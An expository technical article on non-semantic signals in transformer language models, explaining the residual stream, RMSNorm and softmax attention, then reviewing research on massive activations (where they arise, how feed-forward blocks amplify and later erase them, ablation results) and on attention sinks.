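# Massive activations, attention sinks and residual norm growth: the non-semantic signals that pass between transformer layers

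## What transformer layers pass to one another, and what a typed interface would require

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer receives a list of vectors from the layer below, adds something to every vector, and passes the list on. Much of what these vectors contain depends on the text, such as which word is at a given position, what the sentence is about, and which word is likely to come next. But some of it hardly depends on the text. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values at the first token almost regardless of what that token is, and many parts of the network attend heavily to that token without taking any content from it. These signals complicate the view that each layer passes the next a message in a fixed format.

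### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding table assigns each token a vector of d numbers. The width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on, the model keeps one vector of width d for each token, called the token's hidden state.

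Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward block expands the vector to an inner width that is typically three or four times d, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to d numbers. A model with 32 layers, such as Llama 2 7B, therefore has 64 blocks. Attention in a decoder-only model lets a hidden state draw only on its own token and earlier ones. After the last block, a final matrix called the unembedding converts each hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

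Neither kind of block replaces the vector that it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. If l counts blocks and h(1) is the embedding, then

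h(l+1) = h(1) + (output of block 1) + (output of block 2) + … + (output of block l)

Whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this and so free up space there. Space is scarce because, by their count, halfway through a 50-layer model the earlier feed-forward blocks contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons write into it.

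*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. An early block that passes a signal to later blocks must therefore use the same d numbers that hold the text's content, even if the signal has no bearing on the text.

### Normalisation and attention weights

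The sum above leaves out one step. In nearly all major models, as Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, note, the blocks follow a design known as pre-norm. With F for the block, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(Norm(h(l)))

The block works from a normalised copy of the hidden state, while its output goes onto the unnormalised original. In Llama-style models the normalisation is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. (LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.) RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain gᵢ:

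RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

The normalized input a block receives depends on the direction of the hidden state, not its length. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4, 0, 0) and all gains are one, the root mean square is 2.5 and the block receives (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Multiplying the hidden state by ten raises the root mean square to 25, so the block receives the same input. Zhang and Sennrich derive the general result from the fact that RMS(αx) = α RMS(x) for positive α. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the normalized output always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains. With gains of one, the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius √d.

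This is only approximately true, because implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero. The code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) uses one millionth, which changes the example by less than one part in ten million. The constant matters only for vectors very close to zero.

Normalisation divides all the coordinates by a single number, so a change to one affects the others in the block's input. Setting the third coordinate of the example to 30 gives (3, 4, 30, 0), and the block receives roughly (0.20, 0.26, 1.97, 0). The first two coordinates are unchanged in the residual stream, but in the block's input they shrink to about a sixth of their former size. The usual account of the residual stream leaves this out. Elhage and colleagues ignore normalisation because, up to a variable scaling, one can merge it into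 the neighbouring weights, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still omits it for simplicity. That is reasonable for tracing which component writes to which, but the variable scaling accounts for most of the effect of a very large signal.

Attention brings in a second constraint. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their results. From the normalised hidden states each head computes three shorter vectors per token by matrix multiplication: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position t, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token j up to t, and divides by the square root of the head's width. This gives a score sⱼ for each token. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

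aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_t))

and the head's result is the weighted average of the value vectors, a₁v₁ + … + a_t v_t, which an output matrix maps back to width d.

The weights are positive and must sum to one, even when none of the earlier tokens is useful to the head. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −10, −10 and −10 give one third each, and so do scores of 5, 5 and 5, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. The head can still contribute almost nothing, but only if most of the weight falls on tokens with small value vectors or if the value vectors happen to cancel. The first token can attend only to itself, so it does so with a weight of one in every head.

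### Why researchers hope for a stable interface

These formulas fix the width of the vectors and how blocks combine them, but not what the numbers mean. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, give a precise but weak sense in which all layers share an interface. They define an interface as a coordinate space common to several weight matrices, so that reordering the coordinates in one matrix requires the same reordering in all the others to preserve what the network computes. Residual addition ties every layer together in this way. In GPT-2 Small they count 301 such spaces, one of which is the residual stream, 768 coordinates wide and shared by all twelve layers. Sharing this space only guarantees that the coordinates are numbered consistently across layers. Coordinate 100 is the same slot in layers 3 and 9, but it may hold quite different information in each.

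A stronger kind of agreement between layers, about content, would be useful to the model itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that a common format lets one component write an intermediate result once for many others to read. Those components may be far apart. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every eligible pair of attention heads in GPT-2 by how closely the directions one head writes into match those the other reads from. Of 28,512 candidate connections, 1,051 stood out, and their median span was five layers, against four for all eligible pairs. Wang computed these scores from the weights alone, so they show which connections the weights permit, not which are used on any particular text, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019. Even so, a format shared only by neighbouring layers would be of little use for connections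 of that length.

A shared format would also help researchers interpret models. The logit lens, a common way to look inside a model, applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the network as though it came from the end. The readout makes sense only if the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations* replaces the logit lens with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at a given layer alters the final hidden states, averaged over a thousand prompts, and uses that estimate to translate the layer's hidden state into the final layer's coordinates. This recovers meaningful words at depths where the logit lens returns noise. But in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts remain largely uninterpretable, and in the last few layers they switch to the word the model is about to produce. If that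 model has a shared format, it covers only a middle band of layers.

Theorists who build transformers by hand to prove what the architecture can compute usually let each layer write only into coordinates that are still zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares the result to a straight-line program: each coordinate receives its value exactly once, and every later layer can read it. In this ideal case, a table could list what each coordinate means. Trained models come with no such table, and the practical question is how closely they behave as if they had one.

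### Four conditions for a typed interface

In programming, a value has a type when its format and the meaning of its parts are fixed in advance for all code that uses it. By analogy, consecutive layers share a typed interface if the following conditions hold.

1. Position: the format is the same at every token position.
2. Meaning: a coordinate or direction keeps its meaning across all the layers that share the interface.
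3. Length: the overall length of the hidden state carries no message.
4. Removal: taking out whatever does not depend on the text leaves the computation intact.

A model applies the same weight matrices at every token, which gives some support to the position condition. But at the first token every attention head returns only that token's own value vector, so the attention block reduces to one fixed linear map there, which is a reason to doubt the condition. Comparing the hidden states of first tokens, punctuation marks and ordinary words at the same depth would test whether one description fits them all.

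The meaning condition mentions directions as well as coordinates because nothing in the forward computation gives individual coordinates a special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour. This still holds with RMSNorm, because a rotation preserves the root mean square and the gains can be folded into the next matrix. So when individual coordinates stand out in a trained model, that is a result of training and needs an explanation.

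Researchers can check meaning directly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a property from hidden states. If a probe trained at one depth works unchanged at another, the property has kept its format between the two. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports this test on a transformer that solves digit puzzles, using 243 probes for facts about parts of the puzzle. Probes from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly across the middle layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 transferred to no later layer. The failure can mean that the early layers encode the facts differently or that they do not contain them yet, and the paper favors the second explanation. Either way, layers can share a format over only part of the depth, which is compatible with accounts that divide a model into stages. Layers that share a format also need not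 be interchangeable, since layers with similar hidden states can still compute different functions, as *No Free Swap* (2026) stresses.

RMSNorm might seem to guarantee the length condition, and for a single reading it does. Over several blocks it does not. Suppose that someone multiplies a hidden state h by a factor c. The next block receives the same normalised input and so produces the same output F, but the sum is now

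c·h + F = c · (h + F/c)

and the blocks after that, which also read only direction, receive what they would have received had the output F been c times smaller. In the earlier example, adding 5 in the third coordinate turns the vector (3, 4, 0, 0) by 45 degrees. The same addition turns (30, 40, 0, 0) by less than 6. No block reads length directly, yet length decides how much each later block can change. Whether that amounts to a message depends on whether the length differs from token to token in a way that later layers exploit, and only experiments can settle this.

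The removal condition is the most demanding of the four. A format may contain constant parts, like the ruled lines on a printed form, and if nobody relies on the lines, the entries are still readable after they are erased. If erasing the constant part of a hidden state breaks the model, that part served some function other than carrying the text's content.

### When a signal counts as non-semantic

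Two tests identify a non-semantic signal. It should vary little between inputs, and replacing it with its average should do no harm, although deleting it may.

The second test is easiest to understand if the signal is written as s = m + r, where m is its average over many texts and r is a particular text's deviation from that average. Replacing s with m removes only r, while deleting s removes both. If the model performs as well with m as with s, it did not need r. If it then fails when m is also removed, it was relying on a constant, much as it relies on its weights, which is why Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe the hidden states behind some of these signals as implicit parameters of the model. If deleting s does no harm either, the model was not using the signal, and no further explanation is needed.

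Deletion can also do damage indirectly. Removing the 30 from (3, 4, 30, 0) makes the first two coordinates of the block's input grow sixfold, even though the deletion doesn't target them. If the model then breaks, it may have lost a quantity that some block was using, or it may have received all its other information at the wrong scale. Replacing the value with its average largely avoids this ambiguity because it keeps the root mean square close to its usual value.

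For comparison, the outputs of thirty related attention heads in GPT-2 fail the second test. Wang fed the model blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model predicts the copy far better than the original because it can look up what came next the first time. When Wang froze the thirty heads' outputs at their averages over a corpus, 94.7% of that advantage disappeared. Freezing random sets of the same number of heads in the same layers removed a median of 1.9%. The thirty heads evidently pass on something that changes with the text. A head that is dispensable for copying may be essential for another task, so the test has to specify what counts as harm.

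The tests do not always agree with everyday usage. A signal passes the first test if it does not depend on the input text. A vector that marks a token as the fifth in the sequence is the same for every text, so it passes, which fits everyday usage because position is a poor candidate for meaning. The number of characters in a line varies with the text, so it fails, even though *Verbalizable Representations* lists it as low-level bookkeeping.

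Four signals are the main candidates, and each poses a different problem for a typed interface. A massive activation is a single coordinate of a single token's hidden state that is about a thousand or more times the median magnitude. It occurs only on a few "spike tokens", usually the first token and sometimes a delimiter, so it may violate the position condition. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads regardless of its meaning, which raises the question of whether heads need a place to put their attention weight that doesn't depend on the text. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is unusually large at many tokens and layers, so a slot in the shared format may serve a purpose other than carrying content. Residual norm growth is the increase with depth in the length of ordinary tokens' hidden states. It matters for the length condition because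 adding the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

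## Massive activations: how a few huge values are written, carried and erased

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported coordinates with magnitudes of up to 3,000 in the hidden states of GPT-2. Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues showed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that such values occur in many models, but only in a handful of places. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same depth.

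The main example is Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096. For a short sentence, the hidden state at any one depth contains about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. In one measurement, the four had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Massive values always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of two tokens, the first token of the text and the first period or newline. If the text has no period or newline, they occur only in the first token.

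In Llama 2 13B, the massive activations are at coordinates 2100 and 4743 and occur only on the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B, they reach 7,100 and also appear on delimiters and on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The chat versions of Llama 2 have largely the same values in the same places as their base models.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 models, including newer ones such as Gemma 3 and Phi-4. OLMo 2 7B has no massive activations. In the other models, the values are again few and confined to a few fixed coordinates, but they are less strictly limited to particular tokens. In Falcon 7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, words such as "polished" and "cold" can have them too. Gemma 3's values are large enough to overflow the common 16-bit number format, whose limit is about 65,000.

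### Setting the values to zero and to their average

To find out whether the model uses these values, Mingjie Sun and colleagues overwrote them where they first appear (the output of layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and of layer 4 in the 13B model) and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They replaced the values either with zeros or with each value's average over 100 other texts. They then measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is 1 for a perfect predictor, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

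| Model and intervention | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score around 40% on these tests, since three of them offer two answers and the other two mostly offer four. Zeroing four massive activations therefore reduced a working model to chance, while zeroing four values of ordinary size had no effect. Massive activations in these models easily meet both criteria for a non-semantic signal, because they vary little from text to text and the model does not depend on the variation that remains.

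When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 18 models, replacing the massive activations with their averages again did almost no harm. In the worst case, Gemma 3 12B run without its usual start-of-text token, perplexity on one corpus rose from 24.9 to 26.8. Setting the activations to zero had effects that varied much more between models. It raised the WikiText perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B from 7.26 to about 18,400, that of Mistral 7B from 4.99 to about 26 million, and that of Falcon 7B from 10.9 to 110. But it raised Gemma 2 9B's perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09 and Phi-4's from 6.08 to 6.23, and it hardly changed that of GPT-2 and OPT 6.7B.

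Owen and colleagues found no feature that clearly separates the fragile models from the robust ones. There is a weak tendency for damage to be worst where the values jump up within the first few layers and then stay flat. Falcon 2 11B, whose values climb in several steps through the middle layers, loses little. This may be partly because the intervention acts at only one depth, so in a model that writes its massive activations in several steps, later blocks can write them again. The small losses in Falcon 2 and OPT therefore do not prove that these models could run without massive activations. In all the models, however, a constant can replace the actual value.

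### Written once, carried by addition, erased near the end

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest magnitudes through every block of several models and separately examined what each block added. In Llama 2 7B, the huge values first appear at block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, which adds them in a single step. They stay almost level until block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates. The huge values stay in the residual stream until a block subtracts them, so no block has to maintain them.

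The same pattern of step-up block, plateau and step-down block appears in the other models they examined, including the Qwen3 models of 2025:

| Model | Blocks in total | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

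Even-numbered blocks are feed-forward and odd-numbered blocks are attention. In this table, only feed-forward blocks write massive activations. Attention blocks help erase them, and in Qwen3 14B one attention block erases them alone.

The spikes have to be erased because, after the last block, the model normalises each hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Any spikes still present would make up nearly all of the normalised vector, so the model would make much the same prediction after every spike token. This would do little harm at the first token, from which almost nothing can be predicted anyway, but a good deal at a period, where the model has to predict the first word of the next sentence.

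In Gemma 2 2B and several Gemma 3 models, the values keep rising with depth instead of reaching a plateau. Owen and colleagues suspect this is because these models normalise the output of each block as well as its input.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

How can one block turn an ordinary input into a value of 2,600? The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each inner unit multiplies two numbers that both come from the same input. Let x be the normalised hidden state. Following Shangwen Sun and colleagues, fold the learned gains of RMSNorm into the weights, so that x always has length √d. Inner unit i has two weight vectors, pᵢ (the "gate") and qᵢ (the "up" projection), and the block's output in coordinate k is

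yₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ · SiLU(pᵢ·x) · (qᵢ·x)

where wₖᵢ is the weight from unit i to coordinate k. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones: SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. On 1,024 sentences, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that for spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks of Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely alters either the length or the direction of the vector of gate values. One can therefore leave it out:

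yₖ ≈ Σᵢ wₖᵢ (pᵢ·x)(qᵢ·x) = xᵀUₖx, where Uₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ pᵢqᵢᵀ

This is a quadratic form in x. Since xᵀUₖx and xᵀUₖᵀx are the same number, only the symmetric part Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2 counts. A symmetric matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and for each of them an eigenvalue that gives the amount of stretch. With unit eigenvectors s₁, …, s_d and eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d,

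yₖ ≈ λ₁(s₁·x)² + λ₂(s₂·x)² + … + λ_d(s_d·x)²

For most coordinates k no single term stands out. For the spike coordinates one eigenvalue is larger than the rest by orders of magnitude. Call it λ* and its eigenvector s*. Because s* has length 1 and x has length √d, their dot product is √d·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, and so

yₖ ≈ λ*(s*·x)² = λ* · d · cos²θ

(The paper prints √d·cos θ in its last line, where the square has evidently dropped out.)

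The factor d makes the amplifier very selective. When d = 4,096, an input that points in a random direction has a cos²θ of 1/4,096 on average, so the block writes about λ*. For an input at 60 degrees to s*, cos θ is 0.5 and the block writes 1,024·λ*. If λ* were 2.5, the block would write about 2.5 in that coordinate for the random input and about 2,600 for the one at 60 degrees. These angles are only illustrative, but they show that the output can be extreme even when neither the weights nor the input is.

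The spike coordinates of Llama 2 7B also share nearly the same s*. An input that triggers one therefore triggers the other, and the ratio between the two outputs is the ratio of their eigenvalues. This explains why the values have fixed proportions and opposite signs. Mingjie Sun and colleagues report averages of 2,557 and −1,507 for the two largest values.

The large eigenvalues come from a few inner units in the step-up and step-down blocks. These units have very large output weights wₖᵢ, and their gate and up vectors are almost parallel. If the two vectors were exactly parallel, with qᵢ = c·pᵢ, unit i would contribute c·wₖᵢ·(pᵢ·x)², which depends only on the component of x along pᵢ. One such unit with large output weights to two coordinates would be enough to make both spike together.

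Other researchers found the same mechanism by studying the weights. Shangwen Sun and colleagues report that Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) identified "massive weights" that are closely tied to massive activations and that make performance collapse when disturbed, and that Yu and colleagues (2024) described strongly aligned "super weights" that can induce the activations. These results fit an earlier one by Zhao and colleagues (2023), who showed that zeroing an outlier weight in a normalisation layer of Llama 2 13B ruins the model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues point out that this weight belongs to coordinate 2100, one of the model's two spike coordinates.

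Shangwen Sun and colleagues worked out the mechanism in detail for Llama 2 7B, and say that it is broadly the same in other models, though some details differ. Massive activations can also form without the gated product, as they do in GPT-2 and OPT, which have ordinary feed-forward blocks. In OPT, they build up gradually over many layers.

### One emergence layer, and the part played by the gains

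In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer, which they name the massive emergence layer, in each of the ten models they list. For Qwen3 8B this is layer 7, whose feed-forward block is block 14, the same step-up block that the independent analysis in the table above identified. For Qwen2.5 7B they give layer 4, which corresponds to block 8, but the table has a second step-up block one layer later, so "a single layer" slightly simplifies what happens in that model. They place the emergence layer of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 6 but that of its instruction-tuned version at layer 7. This shift is hard to reconcile with the finding that tuning Llama 2 left its massive activations where they were.

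Their main addition concerns the gains of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. RMSNorm scales every vector to the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by its gain, so vectors whose large coordinates have large gains come out longer. In layers 1 to 6 of Qwen3 4B, the first token's vector comes out about as long as those of the other tokens. In layer 7 it comes out far longer, and more of its squared length lies in the coordinates with the highest gains. The feed-forward block then enlarges it further.

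This is compatible with the quadratic account, which absorbs the gains into the weights. If the gains favour the first token's large coordinates, then in that account λ* is larger and the direction s* leans towards those coordinates.

Shi and colleagues then removed each part of the emergence layer in turn. Without the normalisation step, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, a large value still appeared on the first token in the middle layers, then faded with depth. The emergence layer's feed-forward block is therefore the main source of the spike, and the gains set its size, but other layers can evidently produce a weaker one. Shi and colleagues also report that large values return on the first token within the last two layers, but do not explain how.

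### Why first tokens and delimiters set it off

The amplifier responds to any input close enough to s*. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested which tokens trigger it by placing each vocabulary item at the start of a sequence. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items became spike tokens. The proportion was 99.9% in Qwen3 8B, and the lowest among seven models was 98.4%, in the two Qwen2.5 models. The same items rarely spike later in a text, so spiking depends almost entirely on a token's position.

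Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention block acts on it as a fixed matrix. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that in the early layers this matrix turns the token's hidden state towards s*. At later positions, attention mixes in information from other tokens, which breaks the alignment.

This argument is incomplete, because a fixed matrix can push 32,000 embeddings in one direction only if they have something in common. The exceptions suggest that they do, and that they seem to have acquired it in training. The few items that fail to spike are mostly rare characters from little-used scripts, whose embeddings have stayed close to their random starting values because training hardly ever updated them. The other embeddings need not share much. Just before the step-up block, the hidden states of different spike tokens still point in clearly different directions, and the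 amplifier requires only a sufficient component along s*.

Many tokenizers can put a special start-of-text token in front of the input. Mingjie Sun and colleagues mostly left it out, and in Llama 2 it makes no difference to which positions and coordinates spike. But when Owen and colleagues ran every model with and without the token, Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models had no massive activations without it, even though another token still came first. In these models, the token's identity matters as well as its position. They also predict very badly without the start token, with the WikiText perplexity of Gemma 2 9B rising from 6.4 to 123. The missing spike is probably not the whole reason, since zeroing the spike in the same model raised perplexity only to 7.1.

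Unlike the first token, delimiters can attend to other tokens, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that they spike because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. This also results from the RMSNorm gains. For example, with gains (3, 1, 1, 1), RMSNorm turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into (6, 0, 0, 0) but leaves (0, 2, 0, 0) unchanged, although the two vectors start with equal length. The embeddings of periods and newlines point in nearly the same direction as the gain vector, so they are unusually long after normalisation. A token's attention score for itself is the dot product of its own query and key, which both grow with that length, whereas only the query grows in its score for another token. In many heads the delimiter therefore attends mostly to itself. Its attention output is then close to what it would be if it were the first token, so the same fixed matrix applies and its hidden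 state ends up near s*.

This doesn't explain why only the first period or newline spikes in Llama 2 7B. Later periods have the same embedding and should attend to themselves just as strongly.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues offer a different sort of explanation, based on what training would gain from the arrangement. Every later token can attend to the first one, so a constant stored there is available to all of them. A period carries little meaning, so overwriting it loses little. And if the spike appears only after a few layers, attention can first copy whatever meaning the token has to other positions. These suggestions are plausible and compatible with the mechanism, but nobody has tested them directly.

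### What normalisation makes of a spike token

Blocks never receive the value 2,622. They receive the hidden state after RMSNorm, and for a spike token that is a very different vector. Suppose that a token in Llama 2 7B has magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 in its two spike coordinates and 0.2 in each of the other 4,094. Then

RMS = √((2,622² + 1,547² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 47.6

The two spikes contribute nearly all of this. Dividing by 47.6 and ignoring the gains gives the first row below. The second row repeats the calculation for the smaller pair of values measured in that model, which, judging by its ratio, belongs to the second spike token. The third row is for a token whose coordinates all have magnitude 0.2.

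| Token | Spike coordinates before | Spike coordinates after | Other coordinates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spike token | 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Second spike token | 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary token | none | none | 1 |

Normalisation limits each value to √4,096 = 64, so the spikes become moderate. It also shrinks the spike token's ordinary coordinates, which reach the next block at about 1/240 of the strength they would have had without the spikes.

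After normalisation, the two spike tokens also become nearly identical, although one has spikes three times as large as the other. Their cosine similarity would be above 0.999 even if their remaining coordinates had nothing in common. In Llama 2 7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared spike tokens before and after the step-up block and found that cosine similarities rose from varied values to almost 1. Shi and colleagues found the same for the first token of Qwen3 4B across questions, mathematics and open-ended text, and the emergence layer stayed the same when they varied the input length from about ten tokens to over a thousand. Qwen3 4B adds no start-of-text token, so an identical first token cannot explain the similarity.

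This also explains why using averages in the intervention did no harm. The spikes in Llama 2 7B do vary between texts, with a standard deviation of 141 around 2,557 for one coordinate and of 83 around −1,507 for the other. The larger deviation is about 700 times the median magnitude, but each is only 5.5% of its mean. This is what one would expect if the two spikes grow and shrink together, and normalisation removes a common factor.

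This makes the erasure harder to understand, because a step-down block also reads a normalised input. It gets practically the same vector from a token with spikes of 2,622 and 1,547 as from one with spikes of 802 and 477, yet to cancel the spikes it would have to subtract about three times as much from the first token as from the second. The difference in spike size shows up only in the small ordinary coordinates, which are 0.004 for the first token and 0.014 for the second. Step-down blocks may use that difference, or they may only partly cancel the spikes of some tokens. The observation that their outputs match the spikes in magnitude doesn't settle which.

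Zeroing the massive activations removes the constant vector but also makes the token's ordinary coordinates 240 times larger in the next block's input, so the experiment by Mingjie Sun and colleagues cannot separate the two effects.

Shi and colleagues propose WeMask, which zeroes the first token's input to attention in the coordinates where RMSNorm has its largest gains, from the emergence layer onwards. They reason that the constant vector makes attention too rigid, so weakening it should help. As controls, they zeroed the same share of coordinates chosen at random or by largest magnitude. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two answers per question, a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B scored 80.3% without masking. It scored 81.0% with half of the coordinates masked by gain, 56.0% with a random half masked, and 49.2%, about chance, with the largest half masked.

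Masking by magnitude certainly removes the spikes. The mask is described as acting on the attention input, which suggests that it is applied after normalisation. If so, the remaining coordinates keep their size, and losing the constant must be enough by itself to cause the collapse, at least in this model.

The same results are evidence against the paper's interpretation of WeMask. If deleting the largest coordinates breaks the model and deleting the half with the highest gains is harmless, then most of the coordinates that matter don't have high gains, and WeMask probably leaves the spikes intact. Its benefits are also small. Without retraining, it raised average accuracy over five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%, and it made Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse on all five. Masking every coordinate of the first token's attention input lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy to 37.9%, but the model reached 62.2% when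 fine-tuned with that mask in place, so a model can evidently unlearn much of its dependence on this vector.

From the step-up block to the step-down block, a spike token supplies later blocks with a vector that the weights determine almost completely. The text mainly affects where the vector appears, for instance at the first period. Any key or value that an attention head computes from the vector is also nearly constant, so it acts as an extra stored parameter for the head. Most heads use it as a place to put unneeded attention. Mingjie Sun and colleagues compare it to the bias term b in a linear layer y = Wx + b.

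This clearly fails the position condition of a typed interface. At the same depth in Llama 2 7B, two coordinates hold over 99.9% of the squared length of a spike token's input, while an ordinary token's input is spread over thousands. The period's own content stays in the residual stream at its original size, and blocks can read it again once the spikes have been cancelled. But in the 57 blocks between the writing and cancelling of the spikes, feed-forward blocks add nearly the same vector to that token whatever the sentence was about.

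## Attention sinks: how a head uses a fixed token to do almost nothing

The term "attention sink" goes back to Xiao and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that language models direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text. Sinks matter for sliding-window attention, which saves memory by letting each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Xiao and colleagues showed a model keeps its performance in this setting only if the sinks stay available. Other researchers had described the same pattern in 2019 under names such as "null attention" and "no-op".

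Xiao and colleagues traced sinks to the softmax, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). When no token matches a head's query, the head's spare attention weight still has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. In large models, most of the weight can be spare. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the start-of-text token for a typical prompt. Shi and colleagues also found strong sinks in a newer model, Qwen3 4B, released in 2025, starting in the layer right after the massive activation appears.

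### How a sink turns a head down

Let a be the weight that a head gives to the sink, v_s the sink's value vector, and u the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by the attention they receive. The head's output is then

output = a·v_s + (1 − a)·u

If v_s is close to zero, the output is approximately (1 − a)·u. The other tokens still determine its direction, but putting more attention on the sink (a larger a) makes it smaller.

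The value of a depends on the gap g between the sink's score and the scores of the other tokens. If n other tokens all have the same score, the softmax gives

a = exp(g) / (exp(g) + n)

| Gap g | Sink's share with 1,000 other tokens | Sink's share with 100,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97% |

With 1,000 other tokens, the head's output is 87% of its full size when the sink's score is 5 above theirs and about 4% when it is 10 above, so raising that one score by 5 cuts the output by a factor of 20. If the gap is 10 and one other token matches well enough to score as high as the sink, that token receives 49% of the attention, which restores much of the output. In longer texts, the gap must be larger to keep the output as small, because the small weights of the other tokens add up.

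The formula also shows why dropping the sink from a sliding window does so much harm. If the sink had 96% of the weight, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, so each grows 25-fold. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds the full weighted average of the values in the window. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) says that every head needs a sink, and it describes a related role for the first few dozen tokens of a document, which it calls "anchors". In its account, queries don't need the anchors' content, but the anchors' scores keep the softmax denominator at the size the model learned to work with.

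A head could in principle also produce nothing by attending to several tokens whose value vectors cancel. Once most of the attention is on one token, this is no longer possible, as Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and the longest value vector has length V. Then

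‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + ε·V) / (1 − ε)

For example, if the sink receives 96% of the attention and the head's output is at most 5% of the length of the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can be at most about 9% of that length. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and to reproduce all other tokens. In the runs they tested, training produced a sink with a value vector near zero and never produced cancellation.

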